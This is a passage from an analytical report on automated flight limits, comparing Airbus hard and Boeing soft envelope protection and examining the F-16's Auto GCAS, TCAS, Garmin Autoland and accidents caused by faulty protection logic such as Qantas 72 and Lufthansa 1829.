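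### Why Airbus wants the pilot to pull without thinking

The argument for hard limits starts with what a frightened pilot must do when a terrain warning sounds. In a conventional airliner, the pilot applies full thrust, raises the nose by about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, then holds it at the point where the control column just begins to vibrate. At that rate, reaching 20 degrees from level takes almost seven seconds. Pulling up faster risks a stall or structural damage. Rogers, who opposed Airbus's design, accepted that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay a recovery.

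A hard limit removes the need for that judgement. Under the Airbus procedure, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and applies full thrust. The software then gives as much lift as its limits allow and retracts the speed brakes, the wing panels that reduce lift. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with its speed brakes still extended. Rogers quotes the Colombian investigators' estimate that an aircraft held perfectly at the vibration point could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact. He counts Cali among the accidents that fly-by-wire might have prevented.

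Airbus's John Lauber also told Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, that the design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations in which anyone would need more than 2.5 g. Airline pilots rarely feel more than 1.25 g in a whole career, so a pilot who pulled 3.5 g would be doing it for the first time, in an emergency. Lauber objected to adding an override button because crews would need training in when to press it, and there was no data on which to base the training.

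The argument's weak point is that a pilot benefits from a full pull only if he trusts the limit enough to make one, and Airbus could not fix that in software. Rogers found in 1999 that none of the American airlines flying these aircraft had adopted Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent, so their pilots were using a technique designed for aircraft without the limits.

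### Why the pilots' union wants the last half-g

An airliner is certified for 2.5 g, but its structure must withstand 50% more, or 3.75 g, before it fails. The case for soft limits rests on this margin, which the A320's hard limit prevents pilots from using.

Rogers argued that the margin above 2.5 g is often larger than 50%. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds carries a total load of about 424,000 pounds at 2.5 g, and about 637,000 pounds with the 50% added. Once it has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, that 637,000-pound load corresponds to 4.9 g. But he conceded that no engineering analysis supports flying to 4.9 g. The total load may be all that matters for the wing, but the load on an engine mounting or a cargo floor rises with every extra g, however much fuel the aircraft has burned.

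The margin matters because using it reduces the height lost in a pull-out. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed V, and the pilot recovers at a constant load factor n, the height lost is roughly (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)], where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 300 knots in a 30-degree dive, the loss is about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 380 feet at 3.75 g. The formula assumes constant speed and an instant pull, so real recoveries take more height. If the ground is 500 feet below, the software's 2.5 g limit would make a crash certain, while a 3.75 g pull might avoid it. Rogers considered overstressing the aircraft preferable to hitting the terrain.

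He also doubted that designers can foresee every emergency. The F-16 fighter had hard limits based on calculations that had missed one kind of deep stall. When pilots got into it, the software blocked the control movements they needed to get out, and they had to eject. The designers later added a manual override. The A320 had a lock to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, which no pilot wants to do. In September 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and skimmed along the water with too little weight on its wheels. The software treated it as still flying and kept reverse thrust locked, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

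He proposed a button on the stick that would add half a g per press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber replied that an extra half-g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a stall.

Each man is right at certain speeds. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so a wing can produce 2.5 g only at 1.58 times its normal stall speed or more. An aircraft on approach, at about 1.3 times its stall speed, stalls at 1.7 g, well below the structural limit of 2.5 g. At that speed the angle-of-attack limit acts first, and pulling past it would lose lift, so a pilot trying to miss a hill would want this limit. In a fast dive the load limit acts first, and pulling past it would give more lift at some risk to the structure. A pilot who could see that 2.5 g would not be enough to avoid the ground would take that risk. By the endorsement test, the stall limit is error mitigation almost every time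 it acts on a correct reading, while the load limit is error mitigation unless the aircraft is too close to the ground to pull out at 2.5 g.

Some engine limits do worse on this test. Rogers reports that one airline had capped the thrust of its A319s at 22,000 pounds per engine, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500 and the engines could produce 30,000. Airlines do this to save fuel and reduce engine wear. In simulator runs through one pattern of wind shear (a sudden change of wind that robs an aircraft of lift), crews lost an average of 495 feet of altitude with a weaker engine setting and 395 with a stronger one. No pilot sinking towards a runway would agree to lose another 100 feet to reduce maintenance costs. On the MD-90, McDonnell Douglas let pilots get extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar.

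### Flying both designs at an imaginary mountain

Rogers's committee compared hard and soft limits in real aircraft, which gives better evidence than a simulator. Its pilots flew simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle.

The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage when the pilots made a set input and left it alone. When they corrected as they flew towards a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and load factors, so it spent less time below its starting height, but it did not necessarily lose less height. Pilots also did better in the 777 with an aggressive pull to 17.5 degrees than with the standard pull of 3 degrees per second.

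The committee nevertheless preferred soft limits, which it called a subjective judgement. It reasoned that designers might not have foreseen some situation in which a pilot would need all the lift the wing could produce. Ideally, it wanted pulling the controls fully back to take the aircraft straight to a hard limit, and a separate action to remove that limit. This report would call that a soft limit, although the aircraft would handle like an Airbus until the pilot removed it.

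These tests probably understate the case for hard limits. Airbus's main claim is that the limits help startled pilots, but nobody in the tests was startled, because the pilots knew that the manoeuvre was coming and that the mountain was imaginary. The tests could hardly assess the union's main claim either, since it concerns situations that nobody has foreseen, and a planned test can't include those.

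Pilots' opinions don't help much in deciding between hard and soft limits. Brennan and Li cite a 1995 survey in which only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits, and they note that pilots tend to prefer whatever they fly.

### China Airlines 006

Advocates of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when a right-hand engine lost power. The autopilot held the wings level with more and more aileron while the aircraft slowed. The captain was focused on the engine problem and did not correct with the rudder. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two minutes.

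This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* gives peak loads of 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, the second more than twice the certified limit. Large parts of the tail came off. The crew regained control below 10,000 feet and landed at San Francisco. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*, all 274 people aboard survived, and the airline had the aircraft repaired.

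The case shows that an airliner can survive loads far beyond its limit, but it is weaker evidence that pilots need to be able to command such loads. The highest load came about 9,000 feet above the point where the crew regained control, so it did not come from the final pull that saved them. It may have resulted from the tumbling dive, or from a pilot pulling hard on the column in cloud without knowing which way was up. These figures do not establish that the aircraft would have crashed into the sea with a 2.5 g limit.

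Lauber argued that an Airbus would never have got that far. As the speed fell, its low-speed protection would have made the autopilot give up the selected altitude and lower the nose. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but it matches how the protection works. The crew had not chosen to slow down and would have welcomed the intervention. The 747SP also lacked soft limits like the 777's, so Flight 006 mainly allows a comparison of an unprotected aircraft with protected ones. Boeing's later design, with its heavier column and automatic throttle, might also have alerted the captain in time.

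### The last 150 feet over the Hudson

US Airways Flight 1549 is a better test of a hard limit because the protection was active when the captain landed. In the last 150 feet, the A320 was flying slowly enough that the stick commanded angle of attack, and it touched down at about 125 knots, according to the FAA.

A secondary feature of the angle-of-attack protection weakened the captain's final pull. Aircraft tend to rise and fall slowly, losing speed as they climb and regaining it as they descend, in a motion called a phugoid. When the protection is active, the software damps this motion. The damping makes the aircraft steadier at a few thousand feet, but just above the river it opposed the captain's pull and hindered the landing.

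The aircraft never reached its maximum angle, so the hard limit never took effect. A soft-limit aircraft with the same damping might have behaved the same way, and an override button would have helped only a captain who knew about the damping. The NTSB (2010) treated the matter as a gap in pilots' knowledge. It found that training would help pilots better understand how the protection can affect pitch, and it asked the FAA to require airlines that fly Airbus aircraft to provide that training.

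In a 777, the captain could have gotten more lift from the wing, but only by manually holding the aircraft just short of the stall with the column. He did not have to do this in the A320 because of its flight protection.

### What the certification rules demand

The general rules for certifying airliners predate this kind of software, so regulators write extra requirements, called special conditions, for each aircraft type that has it. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350 describes a system that prevents the pilot from "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding the load limit. The FAA approved the aircraft knowing that the limit would block choices as well as mistakes.

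The conditions mostly guard against limits that are too tight. Europe's regulator, EASA, proposed that the A350's load limit be no lower than 2.5 g with flaps and slats retracted, unless the wing can't produce that much. Airbus's usual limit is exactly this minimum. The FAA requires the A350's speed protection to let pilots fly up to the overspeed warning, even in turbulence. Under a broader set of FAA conditions from 2023, protections must not interfere with the manoeuvring a crew needs in normal and emergency operations.

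The FAA's *Special Conditions* on general limiting call for a smooth transition into a protection and a design in which the protection's failure does not create a hazard. For the A321neo XLR, the FAA accepted that an aircraft that will not stall needs no stall warning in normal flight, but it set separate requirements for failure conditions.

Regulators have certified both the Airbus and the Boeing approach, so a manufacturer may include an override but does not have to. A condition that protections must not obstruct emergency manoeuvres requires someone to list the emergencies in advance, and Rogers objected that no such list is complete.

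### What the accident rates can't separate

The newest figures appear to strongly favor envelope protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by technology. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and navigation computers, and the fourth, from 1988, added fly-by-wire with envelope protection. The fourth generation has 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the third, and 89% fewer losses of aircraft from the same cause. Fourth-generation jets had flown more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last ten years.

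Part of the 91% gap reflects when the jets flew, because the figure averages over each generation's whole service. Third-generation jets did much of their flying in the 1980s and 1990s, when all flying was more dangerous. But the gap remains over the last ten years, when third-generation jets had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had none. Fourth-generation jets made 21 million flights in 2025. At the third-generation rate, that many flights would produce slightly more than one such accident a year, so ten years without any is unlikely to be chance.

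But the fourth generation has advantages besides envelope protection. Its aircraft are newer, and Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the industry's progress. The third generation includes every 737 from the 1980s to the MAX, flown by all sorts of airlines. The count leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified. It also leaves out suicide and terrorism, so it can't measure how either design performs against a hostile pilot.

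The figures also cannot be used to separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones, because Airbus groups the Boeing 777 and 787 with its own aircraft in the fourth generation. If the whole group had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in ten years, Boeing's soft-limit jets had none. In *Automatic Recovery* (2007), an AeroSafety World editorial, a writer who favoured more automatic protection admitted that he knew of no event in service that settled the argument for or against Airbus.

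With so few crashes to compare, smaller incidents are another source of evidence. Brennan and Li analysed 188 reports from crews to NASA's confidential reporting system, half about Airbus aircraft and half about Boeing. Automation problems featured more often in the Airbus reports and mechanical problems in the Boeing reports, but they found no sign that either design philosophy had harmed crews. This is weak evidence that hard and soft limits are equally safe. Brennan and Li picked the reports from many thousands, and they compared manufacturers, although most Boeing airliners in service are 737s, which lack the 777's soft limits.

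In 2025, Airbus jets made 79% of fourth-generation flights, and other makers' jets made the remaining four to five million. Even at the third generation's accident rate, that many flights a year would produce a fatal loss of control only about once every four years, so the soft-limit jets' decade without one could be partly luck.

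## Systems that take over the flight path

Envelope protection does not account for the ground's location, so a pilot can fly an airworthy aircraft into a hillside with all of those limits working. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, attributed 75% of all deaths in the F-16 fighter to it. Air Force Materiel Command counted 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost in such accidents in the decades after the aircraft entered service in 1979.

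The US Air Force first tried several generations of warning systems, and Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why they did not work. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to understand it and turn the aircraft. A pilot flying low on purpose is usually still in control at that point and about to pull up anyway, so he learns to ignore the warning. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that some pilots turned the systems off entirely. The pilots who needed the warning often missed it because they were disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious. A tight turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots were no safer than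 others.

In late 2014 the Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Because it flies the recovery itself, it doesn't have to leave time for a human to react and can act later than a warning system can. It therefore interferes with less ordinary flying than a warning does.

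### From terrain map to pull-up

The system uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights. According to Griffin and colleagues, the software selects the relevant part of the map, usually a fan spreading out ahead of the nose. The fan leans into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, producing a side-on outline of the ground ahead.

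Another part of the software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. If any part of that path touches the terrain outline, the system commands the recovery, called a fly-up.

The comparison uses the aircraft's recovery path, not its current path, so an F-16 can point straight at a mountain as long as a 5 g pull would still clear it.

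*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account on F-16.net of flying in the back seat during tests in 1998, describes a fly-up. About five seconds beforehand, two arrowheads appeared on the pilot's display and moved towards each other. When they touched, the aircraft rolled at 180 degrees per second, faster than any pilot could have started the roll by hand, and then pulled hard enough to drag at the journalist's oxygen mask. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, a recorded voice said "You got it!" and the pilot had control again.

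Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a fly-up outside testing. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had done it until they watched the recording after landing.

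### A safety system that ranks safety third

Auto GCAS must, in order of priority, do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Griffin and colleagues state that when two of these requirements conflict, the higher one takes precedence. The system therefore goes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

According to Airman Magazine, "do no harm" means the system must not make the aircraft go out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can take. Some of the equipment it relies on has no backup, so the flight computers check that the equipment is working and determine whether a fly-up would be safe. "Do not impede" means pilots must still be able to fly low, drop weapons, dogfight and fly in close formation.

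Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities because a fly-up at the wrong moment could kill a pilot who was in no danger, much as the propeller systems Billings described shut down healthy engines. Fighter pilots can also switch the system off, so if it annoyed them it would soon prevent no crashes. The ranking means accepting some crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, while Doby predicted that it would eliminate 90% of such accidents.

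### The nuisance budget

To satisfy the second requirement, the engineers had to find out when a pilot would stop regarding a fly-up as interference. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew at terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

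This produced a window in which the system should act. It opens at the earliest instant when pilots would no longer call a recovery a nuisance, since acting sooner annoys pilots who had the situation in hand. It closes at the last instant when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground, after which the aircraft crashes even if the system acts. Lyons and colleagues call the window's length the nuisance budget.

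Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because aircraft lose height at different rates in different manoeuvres. An aircraft diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots, as in one of the 1998 tests, loses about 730 feet every second, while one in a 3-degree descent at 500 knots loses about 44. A minimum height set high enough for the dive would trigger the system constantly in low-level flight.

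According to the 1998 account, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. The figure makes more sense as the time left before the last possible recovery, because 1.5 seconds before impact would be too late to pull out of a steep dive. The diving aircraft above descends about 1,100 feet in that time, but a 5 g recovery would take about 2,500 feet by the pull-out formula given earlier for airliners. On that reading, the margin is about 1,100 feet of height in the dive but only about 65 feet in the shallow descent, and it has to absorb every error in the map, the navigation and the prediction. The map therefore has to be most accurate for pilots who fly low and nearly level.

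A limit set this way removes almost no option that anyone wants. By the time the system acts, a competent pilot who could see the ground would already have pulled up. A pilot who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, so his inaction is a reasonable basis for intervening, even though inaction is normally poor evidence of what a person intends. The design of Auto GCAS nearly guarantees that it passes the endorsement test, because its designers measured what attentive pilots do and set the limit just beyond it. The A320's load limit, by contrast, can stop an attentive pilot from pulling another half-g when he most wants it.

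In a few cases, a pilot intends to fly to the ground or accepts the risk of hitting it. Every landing is such a case, so the 1998 version went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear. A pilot forced to land with the wheels up would have to switch the system off. A pilot being chased by a missile might also prefer to risk hitting a hill.

People's thresholds also differ. After one run at a mountainside, the test pilot said he might have waited up to two seconds longer, while the journalist seated behind him thought the system had waited about long enough. Basing the limit on test pilots' judgment makes the system act late, which suits a fighter because a more cautious pilot loses nothing if the system waits until after he would have acted. Even the test pilots wanted more margin than the system would have left. In tests that involved diving at the mountain, none of them would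 let it use a safety floor below 100 feet.

### Fifteen test pilots and thirteen saved ones

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots cared most that the system did not give false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly, because the arrowheads let them anticipate it, and because their own training had taught them the same wings-level 5 g pull. Once their fear of interference had eased, they became much more willing to accept the system.

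The pilots interviewed had tested the system, and Mark Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had directed the 1998 tests, so the interviews can't show how a sceptical squadron would react. Skoog has said that fighter pilots once resisted the technology, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

The pilots the system has saved are better placed to apply the endorsement test. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that two of the pilots involved said one of them would be dead without it. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

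Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so it has an interest in a high count of saves. But a save is easier to check than most safety claims, because the recording shows the aircraft heading for the ground and the pilot not responding. The count has already passed an Air Force forecast, reported in Airman Magazine, that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service of the F-16 fleet. The count does not include aircraft that had the system and still hit the ground.

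### What 0.3 seconds of help costs

Because pilots insisted on having final authority, the test team at first let them override the fly-up at any time with the stick. Skoog, quoted in the 1998 account, said this changed because a pilot who moved the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds during a high-g recovery lost hundreds of feet. This is plausible, since the aircraft in the 55-degree dive falls more than 200 feet in that time and then has to build up the pull again.

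A system designed to limit nuisance activations and leave choices to the pilot waits until the last moment, so it has no height to spare once it starts. It also tends to start when the pilot is disoriented, and a disoriented pilot with a hand on the stick is quite likely to push it the wrong way.

As a compromise, the team let the pilot pull harder during a fly-up, up to the angle-of-attack limits, but not roll or yaw the aircraft. He could also cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing forward with 19 pounds of force. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the version now in service also has an override, and describes a student pilot who regained consciousness during a fly-up and added to the pull himself.

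In this report's terms, Auto GCAS is a takeover with a soft limit. The pilot can cancel it with a distinct action that he is unlikely to take by accident. This protects him from slips and leaves him free to override the system if he thinks it is wrong. It gives less protection to a pilot who is sure he is upright, feels the aircraft roll violently and concludes that the software has failed.

### Will pilots fly lower because of it?

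Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively or use it as a combat tool. The arrowheads that help a pilot anticipate a fly-up also show him how much closer to the ground he can go. The worry is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone does this. The Air Force could test it by comparing how low pilots flew on similar training missions before and after it fitted the system.

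If pilots do fly lower, the argument for the nuisance budget weakens. The engineers measured the comfort thresholds of pilots who were responsible for their own recovery. A pilot who plans to let the system pull up has a different threshold, and his inaction no longer indicates that something is wrong with him. He is also relying on a system that becomes inactive when it can't verify that a fly-up is safe.

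### The same idea in a Cessna

Small private aircraft also crash into terrain, and a ground collision avoidance system might save nearly 100 lives a year in the United States, according to *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025). The FAA has sponsored research on how to certify such a system but has not adopted the results as policy.

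*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 test flights of NASA's collision-avoidance software connected to a commercially available autopilot. The system avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and seldom intervened when it shouldn't have. The researchers kept the military's three priorities and required a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately. They also accepted that "do no harm" can't be absolute, since any system that can move the controls has some chance of causing a crash.

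Hook and colleagues tested another version of the NASA software, with less favourable results. It prevented 98.45% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. They then ran it on position data from over 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California. On 34.05% of these flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily at least once, mostly near the airport during take-off and landing practice. The team had to reconstruct details such as bank angle from the position data, and errors in the recorded height caused some of the false activations. Still, few owners would leave the system on if it took control unnecessarily on a third of their flights.

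Software on an F-16 can use the position of the landing-gear lever to detect when the pilot intends to land, but a Cessna 172 normally has fixed wheels and no such lever. Another difficulty is that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A 2 g recovery takes about four times as much height as one at 5 g, or roughly 160 feet instead of 40 from a 30-degree dive at 120 knots. If the software pulls more gently than the pilot would, it has to start earlier, which leaves it little or no room to avoid unnecessary interventions. LeClair and colleagues partly remedied this by giving the software several escape routes, including turns, so that it doesn't always have to climb over the terrain.

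Airliners have the same problem with gentle autopilots, but their makers gave other reasons for not fitting the system. Boeing told Aviation Today in 2018 that it saw no customer interest and no economic or safety benefit, and that retraining pilots would be expensive. It also said its philosophy was for the pilot "to remain in full control" when pulling up from terrain or avoiding other aircraft. A source at Airbus said the company had looked into the idea but was not pursuing it.

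### TCAS and the collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, to avoid other aircraft. Regulators have required it on large airliners since the late 1980s, according to Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*. TCAS exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed. If a collision looks possible, it first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed order to climb, descend or otherwise adjust the vertical path, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

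A resolution advisory is strictly a warning, since the pilot still flies the aircraft. Its weakness became clear over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were converging at the same height. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two stations, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb, while the 757's issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

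The Russian crew were not careless in ignoring their TCAS instructions to climb. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and a controller was telling the crew to descend. The crew also could not know what the other crew's TCAS had ordered. Had they known that the 757 was descending, they would surely have climbed, so an automated limit that made them climb would have passed the endorsement test.

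The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, afterwards clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the path of an aircraft that is responding to an advisory. The rule takes away most of the pilots' discretion, although their controls work as before.

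The case for obeying an automated instruction is stronger when the hazard is another aircraft than when it is terrain. A mountain doesn't move, so a pilot who can see it may be able to judge how to avoid it. With two aircraft, the right move for each crew depends on what the other does, and neither has time to ask. Coordinated instructions are useful only if each crew can count on the other to follow them, even when one crew thinks it has a better idea.

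Some aircraft now fly the advisory automatically. In 2009 the European regulator certified an autopilot mode on the Airbus A380 that carries out the climb or descent, and Airbus has since offered it on other types. The mode removes the delay while a startled pilot reacts, and the risk that the pilot pulls too hard and creates a conflict with a third aircraft. The pilots can disconnect it and fly by hand. The position in Boeing's 2018 statement differs from Airbus's on this question too.

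TCAS also issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where an order to descend could be fatal and aircraft near airports routinely pass close to each other. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at a few hundred feet near Washington, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global reports that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the accident, a newer system for helicopters consistently avoided the collision, while the existing TCAS did not.

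### Two conscious pilots who left it on

Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for a few seconds, but Garmin's Autoland system for light aircraft can fly the rest of the trip. It picks an airport, radios air traffic control, steers around obstacles and lands. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start automatically.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots aboard. AIN (2026) reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it on, "exercising conservative judgement under their emergency command authority". Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. Hackaday's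 *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* adds that the pilots did not know the full extent of the problem and stayed ready to take over.

The software cannot measure whether a pilot is awake, so it uses thin cabin air as a sign that he may not be. In this case the sign was misleading. RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real-World Emergency Landing After In-Flight Crisis* reports that the automated radio messages mentioned pilot incapacitation, which the operator later described as part of the system's normal alerts. Controllers had to act as though the messages were true, although the emergency they described was only partly real.

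This is a boundary case for error mitigation because no human error was involved. The pilots had responded correctly to the loss of pressure. They also accepted the takeover afterwards, when they were awake and could end it. That comes close to meeting the endorsement test, although they still lacked information about what had failed.

Asking for permission first would have been a bad idea, because lack of oxygen dulls a pilot's judgement before it knocks him out. He often feels fine, so a pilot who most needs the system might well decline it. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 whose crew had passed out for lack of oxygen flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. It is better for the system to act first and let the pilot cancel, and a mistaken activation that starts at altitude does fairly little harm. Auto GCAS needs a much higher threshold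 for acting, because a mistaken pull-up close to the ground could itself cause a crash.

### A take-off flown by software

In late 2026 Brazil's aviation agency certified an automatic take-off system for the Embraer E195-E2, the first such approval for a commercial aircraft, according to Popular Science. The pilot still sets the thrust and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway. The software raises the nose at the right moment and controls pitch and bank during the first part of the climb. No regulator outside Brazil has approved it, and the FAA noted in an October proposal that its current rules are based on the assumption that a human will raise the nose.

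Like an ordinary autopilot, the system carries out what the pilot has chosen to do, so it is not an automated limit. It does reduce error, because pilots sometimes raise the nose too early, too late or too sharply. Embraer also sells it as a way to carry more passengers or fuel from short runways. When airlines calculate how much runway a take-off needs, they have to include a margin for differences in pilots' technique. If software performs the take-off the same way every time, that margin can shrink, and the aircraft can take off from the same runway with more weight.

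Fighter pilots who flew lower because they had Auto GCAS would similarly be using a safety improvement to gain performance. The airline would do this openly, with a regulator checking the calculations, which is a real advantage. But the pilot may still have less choice than the controls appear to allow. If the takeoff weight depends on the software's precision, a captain who prefers to take off by hand would presumably have to leave some passengers or fuel behind.

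## When the limit itself is wrong

An automated limit is intended as error mitigation if its designers built it to stop actions that the person would not endorse. It succeeds only if it prevents more harm from people's errors than it causes through false interventions. Designers clearly built envelope protection and Auto GCAS for this purpose. Whether such a limit succeeds depends on how often it acts on a false reading or a bad rule, and on what the person can do about it in the next few seconds.

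A machine has no intentions, so it can't err in Reason's sense, but its designers can. When software pushes a healthy aircraft's nose down, it is carrying out a plan that engineers made years earlier and that was wrong for the situation. Unlike a pilot's mistake, which endangers one flight, a designer's mistake is present in every aircraft of the type and can go unnoticed for decades until a particular fault exposes it. But engineers can correct it for the whole fleet at once, which has not been possible with pilots' mistakes.

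### One bad unit in three

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send brief spikes of false values among correct ones. Each unit supplied speed, altitude and angle of attack to the flight-control computers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the faulty unit was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. An altitude, for example, could reach the computers as an angle of attack.

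The designers had expected bad data and included a filter. The computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through, as one did on Flight 72. The computers responded as though the wing were about to stall and pitched the aircraft 8.4 degrees nose-down.

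The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet in that time. It fell 690 feet in all. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect for about two seconds.

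Shutting down the faulty unit would have ended the false data, but the pilots had no good way to work that out. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although an aircraft can hardly be too slow and too fast at once. The ATSB found that none of the messages before the first pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls.

The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340, and the certification rules allowed a failure that rare. The bureau also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Reviews, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw, and Airbus redesigned the filter afterwards. This is a fairly good record for a hard limit, despite the harm to the passengers.

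### Two frozen sensors outvote a third

On 5 November 2014 Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing after take-off from Bilbao. At about 19,500 feet, in air at −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position, at an angle of about 4.5 degrees, according to an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015). The aircraft's computers reject a sensor that strays too far from the average of the three, which works if one sensor fails alone. Because the two frozen sensors gave matching readings, the computers eventually rejected the third, which was the only one still working.

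A wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the software lowers the angle at which protection begins. A reading of 4.5 degrees is harmless at low speed, but by Mach 0.675 (67.5% of the speed of sound) the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection became active and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the trouble had started.

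The full pull worked because the maximum permitted angle, 5.8 degrees when the upset began, was still above the computers' false reading of 4.5 degrees. But the maximum falls as the Mach number rises. If it had fallen below 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would have called for a smaller angle than the false reading, and the nose would have kept going down. Airbus warned pilots of this danger in a bulletin a month later.

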